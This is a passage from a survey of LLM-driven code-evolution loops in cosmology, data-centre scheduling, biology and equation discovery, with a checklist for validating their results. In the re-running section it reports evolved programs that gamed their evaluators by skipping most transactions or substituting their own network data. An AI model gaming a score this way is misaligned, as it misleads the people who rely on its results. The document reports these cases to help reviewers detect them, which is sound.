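| Wijaya, English | Script scaled down, not re-optimised | Learning rates, batch size, schedule | 19% of the gain |
| Wijaya, SMILES | Same script | Same settings | 151% of the gain |
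| *Automating ML for Science* | Published programs, half already tuned | Settings in the configuration | About half on two benchmarks, little elsewhere |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Karpathy's script | 14 settings, including depth and attention pattern | As much as code editing by Opus 4.6 |
| Pelleriti and colleagues | Program from mid-run | Up to eight constants | At least the final score in 13 of 15 cases |

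The English result and the tie that Ferreira and colleagues found both concern versions of the same script. Ferreira and colleagues' tuner could change depth and the attention pattern, which Wijaya's could not, and that difference alone could explain much of the disagreement. The models, machines and network sizes also differed, so nobody can say exactly how much it explains.

The starting program has just as strong an effect, as the falling-body example shows. If the linear law starts with c at 2 per second, its error is 10.5 m/s. Tuning c removes 90% of that error, and switching to the quadratic law removes the other 10%. If the run starts at c = 0.39 per second, c is already tuned, so the new law accounts for all of the improvement. Both runs end with the same program and have the same tuning gap, 1.07 m/s. The gap is therefore safer to compare than a percentage of the gain, provided the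 structure and the exposed constants stay the same.

Instructions and feedback affect how well a loop uses either kind of edit. Wijaya's prompt encouraged the free agent to explore architectures, which may have wasted some of its time on SMILES. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that AIDE, an agent that writes machine-learning programs, got better results in 7 of 9 competitions when explicitly told to tune its settings. Without that instruction, AIDE missed easy gains, and a comparison of its programs would partly have measured how well it had happened to set their constants.

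How much structural edits can help depends on the task. If the starting form is already adequate, as it probably was for SMILES, they can only waste trials. But no amount of tuning will get a simulator that lacks a mechanism past its ceiling. Most real simulators are probably in between, with a few missing mechanisms and many poorly chosen constants.

That makes it hard to compare SimAuthor, the one system here that revises simulators, with the others. Labelling its edits attributes 86% of its gain to structural changes, which is close to Wijaya's 81% for English, but Wijaya's figure comes from a control run. The tuning ceilings of SimAuthor's starting programs are unknown. They could be well above the starting scores, because Gemini had to guess the constants without seeing any recordings.

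## What the loops have found in science and computer systems

For some cosmology programs, we know roughly how well the original code can perform with tuning alone, because the researchers fitted its constants before the search began. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) used a two-level loop in which seven models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, rewrote the algorithms and an optimiser fitted each candidate's constants. When both the old and new programs have fitted constants, most of the difference in their performance must come from the new code.

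That still leaves open where the new code came from. A model may have worked out something new, applied a known idea where nobody had used it, or restored something the starting program should have contained already.

### Cosmological algorithms

Two of the four *MadEvolve* runs concern the same problem. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint, regular pattern in the distribution of matter, which astronomers use as a ruler for measuring distances. Gravity has since moved the matter around and blurred the pattern. A reconstruction algorithm takes the matter as it is now and estimates how it was arranged at the start. In a simulation the true starting arrangement is available, so the evaluator can compute the correlation

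r(k) = ⟨δ_rec δ_true*⟩ / √(⟨|δ_rec|²⟩ ⟨|δ_true|²⟩).

Here δ_rec and δ_true are the reconstructed and true densities, split into waves by a Fourier transform. The star marks a complex conjugate, and the brackets average over all waves with the same wavelength, labelled by k. The objective is the average of r over a range of wavelengths, and 1 is a perfect match.

The third run works on radio maps of hydrogen, in which much brighter emission from our own Galaxy obscures part of the signal. The fourth predicts the pressure of hot gas from a simulation that contains only dark matter, which takes far less computation than simulating the gas itself.

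| Starting algorithm | Score before | Score after | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reconstruction | 0.752 | 0.924 | Higher-order gravity terms, and a weighted blend of several density fields |
| Iterative reconstruction | 0.933 | 0.959 | Extra corrections at small scales |
| Hydrogen maps | 0.743 | 0.971 | Separate treatment along and across the line of sight |
| Gas pressure | 0.943 | 0.969 | Pressure computed as density times temperature |

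These scores come from six to nine simulations that the search had not used, so they are not simply the luckiest results of a long run.

The loop improved standard reconstruction by 0.172 over a version whose two constants an optimiser had already fitted. Many of the new terms were already known to help. The expert who reviewed the code said that one step, which blends several versions of the density field with scale-dependent weights, had not appeared in earlier reconstruction algorithms. But after 1,165 candidates, the result was still slightly worse than iterative reconstruction, a method cosmologists published in 2017. The models' training data probably included that method, but none of the models produced it.

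When the loop started from iterative reconstruction, it improved on what Li and colleagues consider the best human algorithm of its kind. This gain is narrower than it looks. The correlation between the two densities compared point by point in space fell from 0.660 to 0.639. On a finer grid, the revised algorithm did better at medium scales and worse than the original at the smallest ones. It seems to be a good refinement for the range of scales on which the evaluator scored it. (An earlier objective that weighted all scales equally had produced algorithms that sacrificed the large scales astronomers need most.)

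The run on hydrogen maps is more convincing. The Galaxy's emission mainly spoils waves that vary slowly along the line of sight, but the starting algorithm smoothed the map equally in every direction. The loop added a filter that treats the line of sight separately and gave separate weights to different directions. By the 52nd candidate it had a program with nine constants that scored 0.97. Later programs with up to 64 constants reached only 0.973. The nine-constant program also beat a human-designed method other than the one the loop started from. Filtering according to where the noise lies is an old idea in signal processing, and the original algorithm used a simpler filter mainly to save computation, so the loop applied a known idea to an algorithm that lacked it.

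In the gas-pressure run, the biggest single change made pressure the product of density and temperature, which is physically correct because pressure is defined that way for such a gas. Li and colleagues had built their starting program from a published method that models density and temperature separately and multiplies them, but they had replaced this with a simpler formula. The loop therefore restored a structure that human researchers had already found, and part of the 63% fall in test error came from undoing the simplification. The harness selected candidates by r alone, which would not change if every predicted pressure were multiplied by ten. The optimiser that fitted the constants did use an error that depends on the amplitude, which helped, but the predicted amplitudes were still off by 90% on average, down from 222%.

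In the first run, the models added a correction for a distortion that arises when astronomers infer distances from the speeds of galaxies, although the simulations contained no such distortion. The optimiser then set the smoothing to nearly the same value in every direction, which practically switched the correction off. A numerical optimiser can therefore make a recited but irrelevant mechanism harmless. However, the mechanism stays in the code, and the automatically written explanation presented it as part of the method. Anyone reading the final program for physical insight needs to check the fitted values as well as the equations.

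Li and colleagues call the evolved algorithms "a patchwork of ideas" and say that even an expert has trouble interpreting some of them in detail. The four runs together cost a few hundred dollars in model fees.

### Models of dark energy

A reconstruction algorithm is a tool, so its terms need not correspond to anything in nature, but a cosmological model is meant to describe what the universe contains. The standard model attributes the universe's accelerating expansion to dark energy with a constant density, though recent surveys have found tentative evidence that this density changes.

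*An LLM-driven framework for cosmological model-building and exploration* reports an experiment in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, modified a physics simulation codebase. Given written descriptions and numerical tips, the agent implemented two published alternatives to the standard model. When it worked directly from the research papers, it got the qualitative behaviour right, but its numbers were much less accurate. This matters for any loop that revises a simulator, because an evaluator cannot tell a wrong theory from a right one implemented with poor numerics.

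The agent also proposed a dark-energy model of its own. It fitted the observations about as well as the standard model, but with additional parameters. That is a weaker result than a tie. Cosmologists often compare models with a measure such as the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of fitted parameters, L is the probability of the data under the best fit, and lower is better. If two models fit equally well and one has two more parameters, it scores worse by 4. *CosmoGen* (2025), which uses a genetic algorithm and no language model to search for dark-energy models, allows only one free parameter per model for this reason. The agent's model was a working hypothesis of the kind a cosmologist could write down in an afternoon, and the data gave no reason to prefer it.

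### Scheduling and placement in data centres

Computer-systems researchers can more easily check a loop's output. They usually test scheduling rules in a simulator already, and they can verify directly whether a schedule ran every job. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the open-source framework OpenEvolve to 11 computer-systems problems in the summer of 2025. In most of them, the model revised a policy and left the simulator unchanged.

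One problem is to finish a job by a deadline using spare cloud machines, which providers sell at 60 to 90% below the normal price but may withdraw at any moment. Every interruption adds set-up time. The best published rule compares the job's progress with a steady pace and takes any available spare machine when the job falls behind, so it can move the job between machines that disappear before doing useful work. The loop started from a simpler greedy rule. After 389 iterations with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had produced a policy that records how long spare machines have recently lasted and waits if they look short-lived and there is enough time.

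The new policy saved 7% more on average than the published rule, and up to 16.7% more. Engineers have long used recent history and safety margins to stop controllers from switching back and forth, but nobody had published this combination for this problem. The search used 30% of the availability records, and the 7% average comes from the full set, which apparently includes those records, so it is not a pure held-out result.

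Two months later, Cheng and colleagues repeated the exercise more systematically on ten problems. They tested three frameworks with each of two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and ran each of the six set-ups three times for 100 iterations. The table gives the best and worst of the six averages.

| Problem | Better is | Human design | Best set-up | Worst set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | Higher | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.850 |
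| Copying data between clouds | Lower | 626 | 690 | 955 |
| Placing experts on processors | Higher | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Placing models on processors | Higher | 21.9 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| Reordering database tables | Higher | 0.692 | 0.729 | 0.710 |
| Ordering transactions in advance | Higher | 2,725 | 4,239 | 3,616 |
| Spare machines, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 95.7 | 112.7 |
| Spare machines, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
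| Coordinating several AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.188 |
| Controlling network congestion | Higher | 69.0 | 115.2 | 69.0 |

The best of the six set-ups beat the human design on eight of the ten problems, but a user has to pick a set-up before seeing the results. All six beat the human design on only five problems. On the one-region problem with spare machines, the main example in the October paper, four of the six did worse than the published rule.

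The human designs also vary in strength. No published method existed for using spare machines in several regions, so the researchers adapted another method themselves. For ordering transactions in advance, they compared the evolved algorithm with a rule that has to decide quickly and without full information. The evolved algorithm could examine the whole batch, try many orders and improve them by swapping transactions, so it is unsurprising that it produced a better schedule.

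### Known ideas in new places

Placing a neural network's experts on processors is a problem that shows in some detail where the loops' ideas come from. DeepSeek's open-source program takes the experts one at a time, in order of load, and assigns each to the least busy processor, which takes about 540 milliseconds. An unnamed AI laboratory had an unpublished version that balances the load equally well in 19.6 milliseconds. In October, the loop started from DeepSeek's program and produced one that reaches the same balance in 3.7 milliseconds. In December, another framework reduced the time to 1.5 milliseconds.

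The program's main trick is to assign experts to processors in a zigzag. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. The program gives the first four to processors A, B, C and D, and the next four to D, C, B and A. Every processor then has a load of 9, without any search. Sports leagues use the same order when teams take turns to pick players. The laboratory's unpublished program also uses it, but the models are very unlikely to have seen that code. They either worked the trick out or recognised that a familiar pattern applied. Most of the remaining speed-up comes from good engineering, since the program handles all experts at once instead of looping over them.

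One evolved program decided how many copies each expert should have by using a method that the United States once used to share out seats in Congress. If ten copies are split among three experts with 47%, 33% and 20% of the load, their exact shares are 4.7, 3.3 and 2.0. The method first rounds these down to 4, 3 and 2, then gives the remaining copy to the expert with the largest fraction left over, so the final numbers are 5, 3 and 2. Cheng and colleagues present this as an example of a model applying an idea from political science to computing. But they also report that the search had stalled after 12 iterations, and that it found this specific method after they added a general hint about proportional allocation.

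Their other examples follow the same pattern. One program checks faulty network counters by requiring that whatever flows into a point also flows out, as electrical engineers do with current. Another ranks transactions by a kind of vote. None of these ideas is new, but a database specialist might not think of them, and a specialist's time is expensive. Each 100-iteration run cost at most $30 and took a few hours, not counting the hours or days the researchers spent specifying the problem and writing the evaluator.

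Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), the tree-search system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, produced perhaps the clearest example of a useful combination. Biologists can measure which genes are active in individual cells, but results from different laboratories differ for technical reasons. Software has to remove those differences and keep the biological ones. The objective averages 13 measures of how well a program does both.

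ERA, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, began with written summaries of nine published methods and improved on eight of them. The best program was 14% better than the best published method. It came from a prompt to use BBKNN, a method that links each cell to its most similar cells in every batch. On the 429th of 500 attempts, the model added a step before the search for similar cells, taken from ComBat, an older method that subtracts each batch's overall shift.

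The checks on this result are unusually good. The search used one dataset, and the final test used six others, with 1.7 million cells. The researchers also added the ComBat step by hand to the published BBKNN program, and it helped there too, which ties the gain to that one change. When they tuned the published methods with TPE, ERA's programs still did better. They ran only five tuning trials per setting, so a method with six settings got 30 trials, while ERA got 500 attempts. But more tuning of BBKNN's settings could not have added a step from another method.

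The researchers then asked ERA to combine 11 methods in all 55 possible pairs. In 24 cases the hybrid outperformed both original methods. A hard-working graduate student might do something similar with a year and a list of papers. Combining existing methods is probably the most dependable use of these loops so far. It works best where the literature already contains many partial solutions and nobody has had time to try the combinations.

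### Forecasts and mechanisms

ERA's forecasts of hospital admissions can be good without explaining why people fall ill. ERA revises its code to lower an error score, which penalises predicted ranges for being too wide or for missing the true number. Over the 2024–25 season, its COVID-19 forecasts for American states had an average score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams.

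That first comparison was retrospective and gave ERA an advantage. Its programs used the admission figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, after any corrections, whereas the other teams forecast each week from the figures available at the time. Live forecasts remove this advantage. According to Google Research (2026), the team began sending them weekly for influenza in November 2025 and soon added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that Google's forecasts had the best accuracy for all three viruses when averaged over the season. A biostatistician who runs two of the public leaderboards is also a consultant on the project, but the team could not have overfitted its forecasts to admissions that had not yet happened.

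In the earlier, retrospective study, 14 of ERA's forecasting programs beat the official ensemble, and 10 of these were hybrids of other teams' methods. A typical hybrid combined a seasonal average or a simple statistical trend with a more elaborate method. One contained a model of how infections spread. The forecasts do not show whether this model is right, because the statistical part of the hybrid can correct the model's errors week by week.

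A second Google project has a similar limit. ERA wrote a neural network that estimates carbon dioxide over much of the western hemisphere every ten minutes, using data from a weather satellite not designed for the purpose. The estimates agree with ground measurements and with another satellite's data from other years. The network improves observation of the carbon cycle but doesn't simulate the cycle.

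Google's researchers tested whether ERA could find a mechanism they already knew, using simZFish, a simulated zebrafish. It turns to follow moving stripes, as real zebrafish do to avoid being swept away. The researchers gave ERA the wiring diagram, which lists the connections between cells, but not the rules for how the cells affect one another. ERA proposed circuits that reproduced the behaviour, kept working with new visual patterns and matched the simulator's true pattern of excitation and inhibition. The researchers compared these circuits with models that ERA built without the diagram, and they credit the diagram with guiding the search to the right circuit.

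This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a loop can recover a mechanism, but the loop was given a wiring diagram that excluded most wrong circuits before the search began. A biologist who has such a diagram for a real fish still has no known correct circuit to check the result against.

Sometimes a loop's most useful product is a simple program that matches or beats a complicated one. Berghaus (2026), in *EVIL*, evolved short Python programs for three tasks: predicting the next event in a sequence, estimating how often a system jumps between states, and filling gaps in a series of measurements. One program per task handled every test dataset without any training. The programs were often as accurate as the best neural networks, sometimes more accurate, and ran orders of magnitude faster. *EVIL Baseline*, a conference version of the work, reports that finding such a program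 takes minutes and less than a dollar in model fees. It presents the programs as baselines for judging whether a more complex method is worthwhile. That modest claim is probably right, since a short program's ability to match a large network may reflect the test datasets more than the systems behind them.

### Recalling a law or finding one

In most of these cases, we cannot separate what a model worked out from what it remembered. In the version of the transaction problem where the program has to decide quickly, the loop started from a random order and arrived at exactly the best published rule. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably read the paper. But a loop evidently does not always find a method that the model has read about. In cosmology, the models failed to produce a well-known method that would have raised their score.

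Equation discovery is a better test, because the researchers choose the law and hide it from the language model, which has to propose an equation from measurements. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2024) set the usual pattern, a two-level loop in which the model writes each equation as a short program.

*LLM-ODE* (2026) applies this pattern to equations for how a system changes over time. The harness keeps several populations of equations and chooses which to show the model with probability

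w_i = e^(−E_i) / Σ_j e^(−E_j),

where E_i is the mean squared error of equation i. For the falling body, a law with an error of 0.1 is 6.7 times as likely to appear in the prompt as one with an error of 2. The rule depends on the units, however. If someone records the same speeds in centimetres per second, both errors grow by a factor of 10,000, and the harness will practically never show the worse law. Anyone who uses it should rescale the data first.

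To discourage the model from reciting equations it had memorized, the researchers removed variable names and any description of the system from the prompts. The model would see that x' depends on x, but not that a body is falling through air. This helps, but x' = a − bx² is a familiar equation whatever the letters stand for, and the agent that Brunzema and colleagues tested often recognized the system even when similar details were hidden.

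Changing the law itself is a stronger precaution. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2025 with *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems. Some take a well-known equation and solve it for a different variable. For the falling body, the textbook gives the terminal speed as v = √(g/k), so a problem might ask for k in terms of v. Others add an invented term to a familiar law, so the complete equation appears in no textbook. On the rearranged equations, the best system they tested found the right form in 31.5% of cases, although each could be derived in a few lines of algebra from an equation the model had certainly seen.

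That system used a small model from 2024, so the figure does not set a limit for the far stronger models of late 2026. Most of the accurate equations that RISR produced had the wrong form, so they would have counted as failures if the aim had been to find the law. This second finding is less likely to become outdated. More of a stronger model's accurate equations might have the right form, but an accuracy score would not show whether they did.

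Recall can be useful to someone improving a simulator. A model that recalls quadratic drag and puts it in the right place has done what the user wanted. Recall becomes a problem when people treat success on familiar laws as evidence that the model will succeed on unfamiliar ones. The material that Ma and colleagues invented by mixing three textbook laws falls between familiar and unfamiliar, as do the mechanisms missing from most real simulators, which are usually variations on known ones.

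### Proofs and fits

In mathematics, how a result was found doesn't affect whether it is correct. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check gives the same result whether the model reasoned, guessed or copied, and however many attempts failed first. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that statement is short compared with the proof.

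A good fit to data has no such certificate. A proof covers every case to which the theorem applies, whereas a fit covers the measurements someone happened to make. Suppose a simulator of the falling body matches the measured speeds at 1, 2 and 4 seconds exactly. Adding

a · t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 4)

to its output changes nothing at those three times or at release, whatever the value of a. With a at 0.1, the new program is wrong by 6 m/s after five seconds. A fourth measurement at five seconds would rule it out, and then one more factor of (t − 5) would produce another program that fits all the data. No finite number of measurements ends this. Scientists reject such programs because they are needlessly complicated and conflict with what is known about drag, and those are judgements about plausibility that a checker cannot make from the data.

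Google Research combined ERA with the model Gemini Deep Think to find exact formulas for the energy that cosmic strings would radiate. These strings are hypothetical defects in space left over from the early universe. Anyone can check the formulas against the integral they are supposed to solve, but only observations can determine whether cosmic strings exist.

Software for data centres falls between the two. One can prove that a scheduling program never drops a job, because that is a property of the code, but its 7% saving depends on spare machines continuing to become available and unavailable as they did in the recorded data.

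Li, Zang and Münchmeyer suggest that an objective for physical theories should combine the fit to the data with the number of constants and with conditions such as conservation of energy. For a simulator, some of these conditions can be stated as theorems about the code, which a proof checker could in principle verify. A program that passes would be internally consistent and have few constants, but it could still use the wrong physical law, since linear drag would also pass.

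## Checking a result before relying on it

No checker can certify that a simulator has the right law, so a reviewer has to look for ways a good result could be wrong. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a computer and save new experiments and an expert's time for programs that pass.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Score the final program again on fresh seeds | A lucky score |
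| 2. Test it on data from another source | A fit to the quirks of one dataset or instrument |
| 3. Retune the starting program with the same budget | A gain that better constants would have given |
| 4. Remove the new component and refit the rest | New code that contributes nothing |
| 5. Repeat the whole run | A find that depended on one fortunate run |
| 6. Test a prediction under changed conditions | A wrong law that happens to fit the existing data |
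| 7. Have an expert read the mechanism | A mechanism that conflicts with what people already know |

Suppose a loop starts from a falling-body program that has gravity but no drag. The data are speeds at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, from a sensor accurate to within 0.5 m/s. The starting program's root-mean-square error against the true speeds is 2.5 m/s. After 100 trials, the best program has linear drag with coefficient c = 0.24 per second, and a constant upward push of 0.1 m/s² that the model labelled buoyancy. Its error is 0.35 m/s, and its predictions are within the sensor's accuracy at all four times, but the program is still wrong because the real drag is quadratic.

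### Fresh seeds and another source of data

The falling-body program draws no random numbers, so it passes the first check automatically. Noisier programs often fail it, because the best of 100 useless edits typically looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods of searching for programs that direct a small language model through competition mathematics questions. Each method chose its winner by accuracy on 30 questions, asked three times each. When the researchers ran the winners ten times on the same questions, accuracy was lower than it had been during the search. On a new set of questions, all three winners did worse than simply asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Re-running the top fifth of the candidates before choosing one gave a better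 winner, for about half the cost of testing every candidate more thoroughly.

A reviewer who re-runs a program should also look at its output. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-ran the winning programs from several hundred searches. The best program for ordering database transactions had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. Another program, for copying data between clouds, supplied its own data about the network links, and the evaluator used that data to calculate the cost. Re-running the program gave the same low cost every time, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the substituted data.

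For the second check, suppose another laboratory drops an identical body and measures its speed over the same two seconds with a different sensor. The linear-drag program passes again. If the program had fitted a fault in the first sensor, this test would probably have revealed it, much as SimAuthor's pulse simulator scored far worse on recordings from a different sensor. But the second laboratory repeated the original conditions, under which linear and quadratic drag are hard to tell apart.

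### What the same budget buys without the loop

The starting program has one constant to tune, g. An optimiser given the same 100 simulations sets g to 8.06 m/s² and lowers the error from 2.5 to 0.86 m/s, about three-quarters of the loop's improvement. The error of the loop's program is still 0.5 m/s lower (the tuning gap), and the tuned baseline differs from the measurements by more than the sensor's accuracy at three of the four times. Linear drag therefore passes the third check, though its improvement over the tuned baseline is much smaller than the fall from 2.5 to 0.35 m/s suggested.

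The same money could also buy many programs written from scratch. Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple ways of spending it. In independent sampling, the harness sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. In sequential sampling, it requests a batch of programs, then adds a few that ran successfully, with their scores, to the prompt for the next batch. It picks those few at random, regardless of score. After ten batches, it starts over with none of the earlier programs.

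The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Each method had a $20 budget for Gemini 2.5 models on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. For ShinkaEvolve, that was enough for 500 to 800 rounds, each producing one new program. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered mathematics, machine-learning competitions and the question-answering programs. A later revision added programming-contest problems.

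| Domain | Budget per problem | Compared with | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one graphics processor | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Contest optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Question-answering programs | 50 to 60 programs tested | ShinkaEvolve | No clear difference | Not tested |

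The paper's title describes simple baselines as "competitive", which is about right. Its stronger claim, that they match or outperform existing methods in every domain, depends on taking the better of the two baselines each time, which gives them two chances to win. Independent sampling alone lost on most of the mathematical problems and competitions. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so another run could have reversed some of those results.

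The baselines also did not match all of AlphaEvolve's results. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its users supplied more expert knowledge.

The most important finding for simulators is that changing what a search may vary can improve the result more than searching within the original formulation. One problem was to minimize a constant by choosing a function built from four polynomial terms. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to make the arithmetic more stable and allowed eight terms. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The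 new formulation, which people designed, lowered the constant by a further 0.0039, about 20 times the gain from searching the original one. Similarly, if a harness lets the model change only c, no search method will find quadratic drag until someone makes the drag law editable.

Differences in prompts can also look like differences between search methods. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints. It found the best packing in three out of three runs with the hints and one out of three without them, though so few runs are weak evidence. But the hints slightly worsened both baselines' results, probably because they were written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt is therefore necessary for a fair comparison but may not be enough.

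A comparison at "the same budget" also needs to specify the unit. Oved and colleagues found that one revision by gpt-5-mini used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs, whereas one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives the revising method about six times as many tokens. The researchers also compared three revising methods with sampling on five tasks using equal numbers of tokens, after removing programs that exploited the scoring. Revision's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It was 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the triangle problem that Pelleriti and colleagues also used. The revising methods were still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so a longer comparison would probably have favoured revision.

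### How builders of these systems have responded

Sakana AI helped with the comparison. Risi works there, Gideoni did part of the research as an intern, and Robert Lange, first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped run the system. Poor settings are therefore unlikely to have held ShinkaEvolve back.

A Google DeepMind result supports the same conclusion. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had language models write computer-checked proofs, and their most capable agent settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Several of the researchers had also built AlphaEvolve. According to Gideoni and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers noted that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at this task, even with a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

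Other developers have found evidence for the opposite view. In *GEAR* (2026), an *autoresearch* agent that kept only its best program stopped improving after 50 of its 100 experiments. Three versions that kept a varied population all overtook it, the fastest by experiment 40. This supports archives over greedy search, but the comparison did not include independent sampling. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) does compare revision with independent sampling, for programs that control mobile-phone networks. With 64 proposals per run and ten runs of each method, revision kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first draws. Both methods had the same number of proposals but not the same number of tokens, which probably favoured revision. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, which uses a deliberately simple agent, reports that repeatedly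 refining a proof has consistent advantages over many single attempts, including in cost.

These results are compatible if feedback helps on some tasks but elaborate methods for using it seldom do. Feedback did help SimAuthor, which beat independent sampling on all six tasks even when sampling had a similar number of tokens. A loop on a new simulator might not beat independent sampling, and the only way to find out is to run that baseline.

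### Removing the new parts

The fourth check separately tests the two components that the loop added to the falling-body program. Removing the buoyancy term and refitting c to 0.25 lowers the error from 0.35 to 0.32 m/s, so the reviewer can delete the term.

Drag, by contrast, passes the check, but the reviewer has to refit the buoyancy constant to measure how much drag matters. If the reviewer deletes drag and changes nothing else, the error rises to 2.4 m/s, so drag appears to reduce the error by 2.1 m/s. Refitting raises the buoyancy constant to 1.75 m/s² and brings the error back down to 0.86 m/s, so drag really reduces it by about 0.5 m/s. Without the refit, the check would have exaggerated drag's importance fourfold.

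*Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models* (Cozzuto, 2026), a master's thesis at Bishop's University, examines how to distinguish useful adaptation from churn, meaning large edits that don't improve what the code does. In the first experiments, small OpenAI models revised strategies for simple two-player games, and Cozzuto read the ten largest code changes from each of three versions of the loop. In the plainest version, two were useful adaptations, two were minor adjustments and six were churn or failures. In each of the other two versions, which also reused material from earlier attempts, five were useful and three were churn. One rewrite of a strategy for holding territory was coherent and so different from its parent that a count of changed lines would have ranked it among the most creative, but its score against the same opponent fell from 50.5 to 39.5.

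Cozzuto then looked for reusable components, which here meant steps that improve a travelling salesperson's route. Over 20 runs, the model kept producing known tricks, most often one that cuts a route into segments and reconnects them differently. A step counted as a discovery only if it worked when moved into other programs, those programs got worse when it was removed, and it ran fast enough to be practical. No step met all three conditions. By contrast, the batch-correction step in Google's ERA, which came from ComBat, did help another program when researchers added it by hand.

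The later experiments concerned delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity. The loop started from a program that always sends each vehicle to the nearest customer. The table gives each solver's average excess over the best known cost on five held-out problems.

| Solver | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| PyVRP, a specialised open-source solver | 0.6% |
| Clarke–Wright, a rule published in 1964 | 7.4% |
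| Evolved programs, second experiment | 17.1% |
| Evolved programs, first experiment | 18.2% |
| Nearest customer | 27.3% |

The loop cut the excess of its starting program by a third, but the result was still worse than Clarke–Wright, a rule more than 60 years old. PyVRP also did better, though that comparison is less fair because each of its figures is the best of five 30-second attempts, whereas half of the evolved programs finished in about a quarter of a second. An evolved program should therefore be compared with the best existing method for the problem as well as with a tuned version of the starting program, which is the least a reviewer should ask for.

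The second experiment also shows how an average can mislead. Loops that could reuse earlier material ended 17.1% above the best known cost on average, while loops with the same budget but no such memory ended 293% above it. The 293% figure includes penalties for 17 of the 20 memoryless runs, which produced invalid output. Of the three valid runs, two ended 7.1% above the best known cost, better than the average with memory, and the third did very badly. In another control, the model wrote a solver directly and had one chance to repair it. A quarter of those runs produced valid solvers, which averaged 7.4% above the best known cost. This is almost exactly the Clarke–Wright figure, so the model may well have reimplemented that rule. Cozzuto concludes that memory made the loop more reliable but does not claim that it led to better routes. A user who could discard invalid programs and try again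 might have done better without memory.

In a final study of 750 results, Cozzuto compared three kinds of memory with a loop that had the same budget but no memory, using three small models on games, travelling-salesperson routes and delivery routes. No kind of memory reliably beat the memoryless loop for any combination of model and task. Memory may still help, especially with stronger models. Ning and colleagues found a large benefit with Claude Opus 4.7, although they ran each condition only once.

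### Repeating the whole run

Scoring one program many times shows how good that program is, but not whether the loop would find something similar again. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. On the task of copying data between clouds, EvoX was the worst of the three methods in a typical single run but the best when the researchers kept the best of 40 runs. Someone who could do 40 runs would have chosen the wrong method by comparing single runs. The extra runs also exposed a fault in the evaluator, which only 2 of one method's 40 runs exploited by skipping nearly every database transaction.

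Researchers often report the best of several runs, which calls for a baseline treated in the same way. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a plain greedy search 30 or 100 times on each problem. To judge another harness's best result from five runs, they repeatedly drew five greedy runs at random and counted how often the best of those was at least as good. Suppose one greedy run in ten matches the new harness's best score. The chance that at least one of five does so is

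1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%,

so the new harness has shown very little. If only one greedy run in a hundred matches it, the chance is 5%. Gupta and colleagues tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, all mathematical, and found none that was reliably better across them.

Suppose the falling-body loop runs five times, and four runs end with linear drag and one with quadratic. All five programs fit the data to within the sensor's accuracy. Their agreement is good evidence that the data require some kind of drag, but the four-to-one split is only weak evidence that the drag is linear, because all five runs used the same language model, with the same tendencies. The quadratic run is the most useful of the five because it gives the reviewer an alternative law to test.

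### Changed conditions and an expert's reading

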